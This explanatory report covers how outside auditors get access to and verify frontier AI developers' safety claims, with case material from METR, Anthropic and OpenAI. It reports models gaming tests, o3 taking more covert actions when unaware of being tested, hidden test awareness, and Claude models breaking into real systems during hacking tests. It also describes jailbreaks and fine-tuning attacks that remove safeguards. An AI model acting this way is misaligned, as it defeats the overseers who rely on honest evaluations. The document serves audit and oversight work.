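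A safe harbour reduces or removes penalties for those who report promptly. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could have reported the June alert without fear of a fine, but would still have been liable for the break-in. However, a record of the alert would also help a victim prove that OpenAI had been warned. Letting victims use the record would preserve much of the deterrent to reporting, while barring them from using it would deprive them of some of their best evidence.

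Confidential reporting lets a developer avoid publicity, but the developer remains liable for the incident. NASA removes names from pilots' reports before sharing them, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Removing names works less well in AI because there are so few leading developers that readers would recognize the one involved from details such as 700 agents attacking an AI platform.

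Until the law changes, developers and auditors can deal with part of the problem by contract. The developer can keep factual entries separate from legal advice, let the auditor read sensitive entries on site, and number every entry. If the register runs to I-60 but the auditor receives only 52 entries, the audit report can state that the developer withheld eight and what reasons it gave.

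## Access to models, staff and infrastructure

Change logs and incident histories cover only what has already happened. A claim that a chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks also covers requests that nobody has sent yet, so the auditor has to test it with new requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, acknowledges in its report on outside assessments that documents describe the safeguards a developer meant to build, which may differ from the ones now running. It adds that reviewers who cannot test a system are less likely to find new ways around its defences.

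Some claims about people are just as hard to check from documents. A form can show that a manager approved a release, but the auditor has to talk to the manager to learn whether they had read the test results.

NTIA, a US government agency, heard similar complaints when it consulted the public about AI accountability. Its *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) reports that respondents named lack of access to the parts of AI systems as one of the main barriers. It says evaluators may need at least documentation, data, code and models, and may also need to know how the company makes decisions.

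### From black box to white box

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took three terms from software testing and added a fourth:

- **Black-box access** lets the auditor send inputs to a system and study the outputs.
- **Grey-box access** also shows some of the internal workings, such as the probability of each possible next word.
- **White-box access** covers everything inside the model. The auditor can read the weights and the activations, which are the numbers that pass through the network as it handles a request. They can also train the model further and calculate gradients, which show how a small change to an input would alter the output.
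- **Outside-the-box access** covers the surrounding information, such as code, training data, documentation, details of how people use the system, and results of the developer's own tests.

Auditors can do almost everything on the white-box list without a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any process they like on the developer's servers but cannot take the weights away. In their comparison of techniques, this arrangement rules out only copying the weights.

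An auditor with only black-box access can query a model but can't try every possible input, so the queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out. The auditor also sees only the combined result of the model and its filters, and can't tell which of them blocked a request. A developer that learns the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help much either, because language models often give explanations that don't match how they reached the answer.

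*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more positive about black-box access and treats it as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries show how the real system behaves and put fewer secrets at risk. The classifier experiments by Goyal and colleagues also support black-box access, because extra queries often helped more than seeing the internals.

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. An auditor can check the hiring tool's selection rates for last year using only outputs and records. But if the vendor claims that no group of applicants could ever produce a larger gap in those rates, no number of queries can confirm it, though examining the inside of the model might at least suggest where to search for such a group.

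### What each form of access can show

| Form of access | Question it helps to answer | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | How likely is a particular answer, including a very rare one? | Work best for short answers |
| Reasoning traces (the model's written working) | Did the model fail, refuse or hold back? | The model may not write down everything that affects its answer |
| Versions without safeguards | What could the model do if its filters and refusals failed? | Tell the auditor nothing about how well the safeguards work |
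| Fine-tuning (further training on the auditor's examples) | Can a little training bring back an ability that the developer suppressed? | Needs skill and well-chosen settings |
| Activations | Does the model register something it doesn't write, such as signs of a test? | Methods for interpreting them are still unreliable |
| A copy of the weights | Do the results hold on machines the developer doesn't control? | Someone could steal the auditor's copy |
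| Production logs | What happens with real users and real settings? | Contain personal data, and may cover only part of the use |
| Staff interviews | Why did people decide as they did, and what did nobody write down? | Staff may be cautious, or may have rehearsed |

Output probabilities save the most work when a failure is rare. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who could only repeat the question would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. With the probabilities, they could read the 0.01% from a single attempt. If the model reasons at length before answering, the probability depends on the reasoning, so the auditor still has to repeat the question.

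Auditors most need fine-tuning access when customers can train the model themselves, or when someone might steal the model and train it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safety measures. An auditor who tested only the finished product would have missed this weakness, because the model reliably refused harmful requests before that training.

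Activations can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. Access to activations also lets the auditor train a small program to guess from the chatbot's internal state whether the user has mentioned being conservative or liberal. If the program can't do better than chance, the chatbot probably isn't tracking the information it would need to pander. This isn't proof, because a better program might still succeed.

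Gradients help auditors find attacks that a person would never think of, such as apparently meaningless strings that switch off a model's refusals. Attackers can find these without access to the target model. Casper and colleagues report that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from people who developed them on an open model and then tried them on the closed ones. Withholding gradients from auditors therefore doesn't stop criminals from finding such attacks.

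Information about how a model was developed can reveal problems that no test of the model would. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual material that others had overlooked, including content related to child abuse. Auditors who know which tests the developer has already run can also spend their time on different ones.

The auditor should choose whom to interview and include people who did the work as well as those who approved it. An engineer may be more willing to describe a rushed test when their manager isn't in the room. The auditor can then look for a record that supports the engineer's account, such as a message from the week of the test.

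### What evaluators usually get

The EU's Code of Practice expects developers of the most capable models to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, without saying what that means in practice. In January 2026 Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed an answer. Their taxonomy has three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before:

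| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries; copies from different stages of training; a version that doesn't refuse; raw reasoning; filters on or off | Fine-tuning; output probabilities; choice of sampling method; the filters' responses | All activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any goal; direct access to the filters |
| Training data | Excluded sources; topics with dangerous uses; subjects of safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents; how the developer selected and cleaned them |
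| Deployment | System prompt; tools and permissions | Non-public connections to tools and data; sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Developer's own tests | Brief statements about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list; how the filters work and perform | Nothing | Exact thresholds; safety training data; rules on staff access |
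| Time | At least 20 business days | The same | More than 20 business days |
| Matching term in the Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

These levels grade access, whereas the AALs that Brundage and colleagues propose grade confidence in an auditor's conclusion.

Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators usually get black-box access, sometimes including the model's reasoning, and limited information that they often can't verify. They also get days rather than weeks to do their work. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so based on time alone, these evaluations fell short of AL1, the level meant to reflect accepted practice.

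On the other dimensions, the researchers found no case of an outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model. No leading developer appeared to have disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires. In one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that OpenAI's internal results did not contradict METR's findings. METR found this somewhat reassuring but had no evidence to check. Government bodies sometimes received more information and access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their filters, along with design details and known weaknesses.

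These findings rest on public documents, so some evaluators may have had more access than was disclosed. Practice has also changed since then. METR soon had access to four companies' strongest internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Charnock and colleagues think developers can already provide AL2.

Generous access of one kind may be of little use without the others. An evaluator with one week can't use thousands of pages of internal reports. Output probabilities can partly make up for limited time because they reduce the number of repeated tests. But some problems need a particular kind of access. For example, a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find through queries, even for someone who has the full training dataset.

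The taxonomy was written for tests of dangerous capabilities and does not include staff interviews or a computing budget. A compliance reviewer would need to add at least the interviews.

Papers define the same access labels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as more than grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopted the three access levels four months later but moved raw reasoning and system prompts from AL1 to AL2. An auditor whose contract promises "AL1 access" or "grey-box access" could easily find that it leaves out something they need. The handover list should name each form of access separately.

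### Reporting the test set-up

An evaluator with the right access can still get a misleading score. An AI agent works through a harness, the software that gives it the task, connects it to tools, keeps track of earlier steps and lets it try again after a mistake. The same model may finish a long task in one harness and never finish it in another. For this reason, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, recommends that evaluators report:

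- the claim, such as whether the test compares models, looks for the limit of an ability or checks safeguards;
- what the tasks involve and which skills they test;
- the exact system, including the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards;
- the budget in steps, tokens, attempts, time and money;
- how the evaluator tried to draw out the model's best performance;
- checks for anything that could distort the score, such as cheating, refusals, deliberate underperformance or test questions that the model had already seen.

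In an example OpenAI cites, the UK's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking ability on simulated networks. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the larger budget. An auditor who stopped at 10 million tokens and reported the result as the model's limit would have understated its ability. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound.

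The other example involves METR, which measures the length of tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a person. GPT-5.4 first appeared to manage tasks of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when those successes were excluded. An auditor needs the transcripts as well as the scores to find this kind of error.

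OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. Many criminals could afford an attack that works in only 2% of attempts if each attempt costs $50, because one success would then cost about $2,500 on average.

OpenAI says it gives evaluators specific advice on getting the best performance from its models. It also provides reasoning traces and other intermediate records where evaluators need them to assess deception, deliberate underperformance or awareness of a test. METR and Apollo Research have used this access since GPT-5. In return, OpenAI asks those who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent.

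That request is reasonable because many customers use Codex, but a determined attacker may build something better. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts used Codex to write a custom harness that kept one jailbreak working across every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. The playbook also doesn't cover fine-tuning, activations or the number of days an evaluator should get, so an auditor would have to negotiate those separately.

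### Models that recognise a test

The written reasoning of some recent models includes comments that a task looks like a test. If these models also behave better when they detect signs of a test, the results will overstate how well they normally behave. Apollo Research argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that outside evaluators can no longer deal with this problem through queries alone.

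In an experiment with OpenAI's o3, researchers edited the model's reasoning partway through a task. When they removed remarks about a possible test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could only send questions and read answers could not have run this experiment.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal suspicions it leaves unwritten. Anthropic looked for them in the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness.

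Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have access to at least a model's raw reasoning and activations, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and all relevant tools. It also wants them to be able to suppress a model's internal signs of test awareness, as some developers can, so that the model treats a test as real use. More generally, if a developer's own evaluators relied on a form of access, outside evaluators should get an equivalent unless the developer shows they don't need it.

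Apollo, like other evaluators, would benefit from wider access. It also advises evaluators to assume that awareness always distorts black-box results, but an experiment on one model can't establish that. The case for equal access doesn't depend on that assumption. If a developer's staff examined activations before concluding that a model was safe, an outsider without access to activations can't check the conclusion. An auditor can list the methods behind each safety claim in the system card and ask to use the same ones.

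Developers describe their own practice more cautiously. The Frontier Model Forum links access to the purpose of the assessment:

| Purpose | What the outsider does | Access the Forum describes |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Repeats the developer's tests, or reviews its methods and reasoning | For repeat tests, a near-identical model with the exact prompts and scoring rules; for reviews, documents |
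| Robustness | Applies their own tests, or attacks the safeguards | A representative model, sometimes with less safety training; for attacks, realistic safeguards and a list of known weaknesses |
| Supplementation | Adds expertise or staff to the developer's own testing | Enough context to work with the internal team |

Supplementation can make a model safer, but it isn't an audit. A biologist who helps a developer design a weapons test can't later give an independent opinion on that test.

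The Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary" for each purpose. This is sensible if the auditor helps decide what is necessary, but a developer who decides alone could use the rule to justify almost any refusal.

### Protecting secrets during an audit

A model shared with outsiders can leak. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its next model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that current arrangements protect the evaluator particularly poorly.

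| Method | What it protects | What it costs the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Special API | The weights stay on the developer's servers | The developer may see the tests; the auditor can use only the functions on offer |
| Secure enclave | The auditor can't see the weights, and the developer can't see the questions | Both sides approve the code in advance, which slows down follow-up tests |
| On-site review | Sensitive files stay in the building | Travel, unfamiliar equipment and work under the developer's eye |
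| Vetted team | Screening and contracts deter leaks | Delays before work starts, and fewer people who qualify |

An API can give the auditor much more access than ordinary customers get, but the developer has to choose its functions carefully. Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of the model's internal values would let someone reconstruct the weights. They suggest a process for developers to object to particular requests and get a ruling.

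A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a 2024 trial by Anthropic, the UK institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for this purpose. It worked as follows:

1. Each side published a mock version of its secret, with the right format but invented contents.
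2. A researcher wrote the test using the mock versions.
3. Both sides read and approved the code. A signed check from the hardware, called attestation, let them confirm that the enclave would run exactly what they had approved.
4. Each side sent its real material in encrypted form. The enclave ran the test, released the results to the authorised person and shut down.

The trial used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for the secrets. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, of which computation took only 71 seconds. At that pace, 20 follow-up tests would take more than nine hours of both sides' time. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a developer would want to hide.

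Two years later, in August 2026, Singapore's AI safety institute and the audit research institute AVERI used the method successfully with real secrets, testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, confirm that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions.

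The enclave ran on Google's own cloud. Trask and colleagues explain that users of an enclave don't have to trust the cloud's owner but do have to trust whoever runs the attestation service, so an auditor should ask who that is. Both trials only put questions to a model, so they did not show that an auditor could study activations this way. Larger models need clusters of enclaves, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between the machines could leak information. NIST, the American standards body, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

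On-site review has a longer record. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. They think auditors could work more flexibly on site than through an API. But *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) notes that existing arrangements are hard to repeat often because they typically involve long legal agreements, a secure facility or tight limits on the questions researchers may ask. For instance, the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in worked in OpenAI's offices on questions agreed beforehand.

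Developers can also vet the auditors. Financial auditors sign confidentiality clauses, train in handling sensitive information and must avoid conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that similar rules could make an auditor about as safe as an employee, and perhaps safer, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. But a small university group may not have the time or money to qualify, so the same few evaluators could end up checking every developer.

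Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, try to match protections to risks. They consulted 39 experts and rated how much each kind of access contributes to dangers such as theft, tampering and accidental leaks. Every kind carries some risk, even ordinary queries, which they rated medium for theft because someone could use the answers to train an imitation. They rated permission to read the model's internals high for theft and permission to change them high for tampering, and they consider permission to change them the riskiest kind of access overall.

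Google supported the project, and the ratings are expert judgements that the authors call indicative. The practical advice is still useful, especially on accounts. Stolen login details and access that outlasts the audit make every kind of access riskier, so Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically and checks for dormant accounts, which place almost no burden on an honest auditor.

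Other controls on their list, such as session logs and reviews of query patterns, would help a developer catch a thief but would also show the developer what the auditor was looking for. To prevent this, the contract could require that the logs go to a security team that is forbidden to share them with the people who built the model.

### Time, computing power and technical help

Access is of little use to an auditor who can't afford to use it, so the handover list should also cover practical resources.

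**Time.** Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they must rely on existing tests and can't rerun the ones that fail. Longer audits take more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. If the model changes during the audit, the auditor will need the change log and time to repeat the main tests on the final version. The list should state how long the audited version will remain available afterwards, so that someone else can repeat the work.

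**Computing budget.** Testing an agent thoroughly can be expensive. Fifty tasks with five attempts each, at 100 million tokens per attempt, would use 25 billion tokens and cost $125,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million. Developers often cover this cost. METR says that companies it works with, including Meta and Amazon, have given it tokens for its evaluations and research. Free credit makes the auditor more dependent on the developer, so they should agree on the amount before the first results arrive. They should also agree on rate limits, which cap how many requests the auditor can send in a given period. A strict limit can leave the auditor with too few results to draw a conclusion, even with plenty of credit.

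**Technical help.** Developers may spend weeks or months finding the right settings for fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor can avoid most of that work by using the developer's code and settings. Without them, an auditor who fails to bring back a dangerous ability may simply have chosen the wrong settings. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer appoint one person to coordinate the evaluation. That person can find the right engineer when a tool breaks. The auditor should describe the fault without revealing the test questions.

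## Checking that the handover is complete and true

A developer can supply every item on a handover list and still mislead the auditor, sometimes unknowingly. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. Staff found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which they thought the models could have reached the internet. An auditor who asked for a list of these incidents that week would probably have received three accurate entries.

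Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, which dated from January. Staff found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, in a set that the earlier scan had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

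Auditors have to check both that the records are accurate and that nothing relevant is missing. Accuracy is usually easier to check because the auditor has a document to test.

### Written representations

Before they finish an audit, financial auditors must ask management for a written representation, which is a signed statement that certain facts are true. Under ISA 580, the international standard on these statements, management confirms that it has recorded all transactions and given the auditor all the relevant information and access they agreed on. Management signs as close as possible to the date of the audit report, so that the statement covers events up to the end of the audit.

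An AI auditor could ask for statements such as these:

- "We have given the auditor every test of this model's hacking ability that we began between 1 February and 30 June, including those we stopped early."
- "No customer has access to a version without the cyber filter."
- "No training run behind this model rewarded or penalised its written reasoning, except the two runs listed below."

ISA 580 requires such statements but does not treat them as sufficient on their own. A manager may sign a false statement out of dishonesty or without knowing the truth. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, and had not noticed the gap earlier. If an auditor had asked a manager halfway through those months to confirm that the filter was working, the manager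 would probably have signed in good faith.

A signed statement still helps because a named person has to answer for it if it is false. Before signing the second statement above, the head of product has a strong reason to ask the sales team whether any customer has an unfiltered version. American securities rules forbid a listed company's directors and officers to mislead its financial auditor. An AI auditor with a private contract can rely only on the general law of fraud and any penalties in the contract.

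Lawyers will often want to add "to the best of my knowledge" to the signed statement. This is reasonable if the signatory also writes down how they checked. For example, if the signatory writes "I asked the heads of sales and infrastructure and searched the list of live configurations", the auditor can interview those two people and repeat the search.

### What OpenAI confirmed to METR

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR assessed whether the model posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR measured its capabilities and used AI to review its written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and revealed many cases of cheating.

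This evidence would have been misleading if OpenAI had trained the model to make its reasoning look innocent, or could get much higher scores with a better harness. METR therefore asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its measurements and monitoring results were not misleading, so its conclusion depended partly on OpenAI answering truthfully.

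The public cannot see exactly what OpenAI confirmed. Sato, of METR, listed the redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong. They include details of the checklist and its wording, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato says none of them affected METR's conclusions. But exact wording matters more for an assurance than for most evidence. For example, "we did not train on the reasoning" supports much more confidence than "we are not aware of having trained on the reasoning".

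METR relied on OpenAI's information again in June 2026, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI updated its answers to an earlier METR questionnaire and gave METR access to the model and its raw reasoning. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of task the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if the model's cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and the model cheated so often that METR trusted neither figure. METR relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

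Deeper access can reduce this dependence. METR (2026) reports that its access for the Frontier Risk Report, which covered four companies, let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

### Sampling tickets and logs

Engineers usually record problems as numbered tickets. Suppose a chatbot's developer has 2,000 safety tickets from the past year, all of which should also appear in its incident register. The auditor picks 60 tickets at random and looks for each one in the register.

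This check starts from the tickets because starting from the register would show only that the registered incidents really happened, and would miss any that were left out. Financial auditors likewise start from delivery notes to find sales that nobody recorded, and from recorded sales to find invented ones.

All 60 tickets are in the register. As with a clean sample of 60 change-log entries, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% are missing, because if 5% or more were missing, the chance of finding all 60 would be at most 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Nearly 100 incidents could still be missing. If one of the 60 had been missing, the limit would have risen from 5% to nearly 8%, and the auditor would have needed to find out whether someone left it out by mistake or on purpose.

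This arithmetic works only if the auditor samples from the full set of tickets. A developer that exports the tickets itself could remove some first, so the auditor should watch the export and look for gaps in the numbering. Checking every ticket that staff marked as severe also makes sense, since one missing ticket could change the conclusion.

An auditor who samples tickets won't find events that nobody ticketed. If an engineer fixed a failure and mentioned it only in a chat message, the auditor needs a second source to find it. A second source can also help the auditor roughly estimate how many failures both sources miss. Suppose the tickets for one month cover 80 failures and customer complaints cover 50, with 40 in both. The tickets include 40 of the 50 failures that customers complained about, or 80%. If they include 80% of all failures, there were about 100 in total. The two sources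 together cover 90, so about ten are in neither.

The real number is probably higher than ten, because a complaint often leads someone to open a ticket, which makes the tickets look more complete than they are. Neither source will include failures that no one notices, such as an agent quietly copying a file. To find those, the auditor has to search the raw logs, and should ask which activity they cover, as the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in did.

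A short register can be a bad sign. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved fairly openly, and METR found this reassuring because it suggested OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour too. If later models seemed to misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

### Reconciling computing records

To look for training runs that the developer has not declared, the auditor compares the total use of the company's machines with the declared uses:

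| Use over three months | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Total in the logs of the software that assigns work to machines | 40 |
| Declared training runs | 22 |
| Serving customers | 9 |
| Declared experiments | 5 |
| Unexplained | 4 |

If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the unexplained 4 million chip-hours come to about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a seventeenth of the 10²⁶ at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. That is too little for a whole training run of that size but more than enough to train an existing model further, for example to remove its refusals, so the auditor should ask what the chips were used for.

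The developer produced those logs, so the auditor also needs to check them against outside records, such as cloud companies' invoices and electricity bills, much as a charity's auditor checks its accounts against bank statements. The finance department's list of payments can reveal rented machines that the logs don't cover.

Even if the totals match, some jobs may be mislabelled. For example, someone could record a secret training run as a speech experiment. To check the labels, the auditor can pick some jobs at random, weighted towards the largest, and inspect the code and the resulting models. A determined developer could still defeat these spot checks until the cryptographic checks proposed for AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits become practical.

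### Interviews and protected channels

Interviews can reveal which records exist. An auditor might ask two engineers separately which test result worried them most. If both name a test that isn't in the handover, the auditor can request the records of that test. The auditor can also ask each engineer what they would want to see if they were doing the audit.

In October 2026 Anthropic made such conversations easier by giving six METR employees what it calls "employee-like access". They received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk. Auditors who work in the office can hear about problems they would not have known to ask about.

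Some staff will speak only if their employer can't find out. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who work on the most serious safety risks for reporting a grave danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law does not list private auditors among the protected recipients, so the audit contract should let any employee contact the auditor directly, release employees from confidentiality terms for that purpose and forbid retaliation.

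Tips can be mistaken or malicious, so the auditor needs a record that supports them. Asking for a single memo the day after a tip could expose the person who sent the tip. Requesting all the memos from the same quarter is safer.

### Comparing the public and private versions

If a developer publishes a redacted report, the auditor should compare it with the full version. METR received drafts of both versions when it wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The auditor can ask whether each change protects a secret or only makes the company look better. The comparison also helps the auditor find reworded sentences, which are harder to spot in the public version than visible redactions.

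*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

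The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was hardly a lie. But it presented an uncertain judgement as a firm one, and the difference mattered. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

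### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

The same 186-page report has a section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning the risk that Anthropic's models cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims of their own. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument into claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the remaining misalignment. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in its previous report.

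Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read Anthropic's internal version, which contained examples that the company had left out of the public one. They had no other evidence from the company for this review because Anthropic had engaged them before it introduced employee-like access. They describe the review as relatively lightweight.

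They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk in July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training, so the conclusion may not hold if the next model is more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

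After seeing the withheld examples, METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring than it would have from the public evidence alone. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, but the public version still gave readers too favourable an impression. METR could correct that impression without revealing any of the examples, by telling readers that they had made its view less favourable.

METR's review tested Anthropic's reasoning but could not test its facts. If staff had left a monitoring failure out of the internal report as well, METR would not have known. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz likewise credits the company for its disclosures on the presumption that it has not left out the worst without saying so. Sampling the monitoring logs would have been a way to test that presumption.

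### When a developer refuses

Financial auditors have settled rules for missing evidence. Under ISA 705, an auditor whose client restricts the work first asks management to lift the restriction, then raises it with the board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If that fails, the outcome depends on how much the gap could matter:

| Situation | Auditor's response |
|---|---|
| Missing evidence could hide a material error in one area | Qualified opinion: the accounts are sound "except for" the possible effects of the gap |
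| Missing evidence could hide material errors throughout | Withdraw, or disclaim (decline to give any opinion) |
| Evidence shows that the accounts are materially wrong throughout | Adverse opinion |

The American standard, PCAOB AS 3105, is stricter about restrictions that the client imposes. If they significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. A refusal alone does not justify an adverse opinion under either standard, because an adverse opinion requires evidence of error. But under ISA 705, a restriction may affect how the auditor assesses the risk of fraud.

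Courts sometimes go further and draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that evidence a party withheld or destroyed would have hurt its case. For lost electronic records, American federal courts can do this only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. AI auditors can rarely establish intent, and developers may refuse to hand over evidence for innocent reasons, such as privacy law or a supplier's contract. Assuming the worst after every refusal would therefore penalize some developers for protecting their users' data, but if auditors ignored refusals, developers could gain by hiding bad results.

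A fairer method is to calculate what the withheld evidence would have to show for the claim to be false. Suppose a developer claims its chatbot refused at least 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks last year, but withholds the logs for two months. In the other ten months, the refusal rate was 99.5%. If the number of requests was the same each month, the yearly rate falls below 99% only if the rate in the missing months was below 96.5%. The auditor can publish that condition and let readers judge how likely it is. If the developer instead refuses to show which customers have special settings, the auditor cannot do this calculation and should give no opinion on those customers.

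The financial rules are a good model for writing conclusions, but they have less force in AI. A listed company suffers if its auditor declines to give an opinion, because regulators and lenders expect audited accounts. An AI developer in the same situation can often keep selling its product. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but that pledge leaves them free to argue about any particular record. Customers and insurers can add some pressure by asking for the auditor's conclusion and reading its exceptions. Auditors can help by stating any exceptions in the conclusion's first sentence.

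### Who controls what the auditor publishes

An auditor may see everything and still be unable to tell the public about it. METR's contracts have given developers very different powers:

| METR's work | What the company could do before publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | OpenAI had to review and approve the text | METR left out the checklist's wording and some other details |
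| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June 2026 | OpenAI could block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information | METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after feedback |
| Assessment of AI research speed, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

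For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence was made public, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

Developers have serious reasons for wanting some control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company that thinks AI is advancing too fast has both a public-spirited and a commercial reason to keep such information from its rivals. METR itself considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental leaks.

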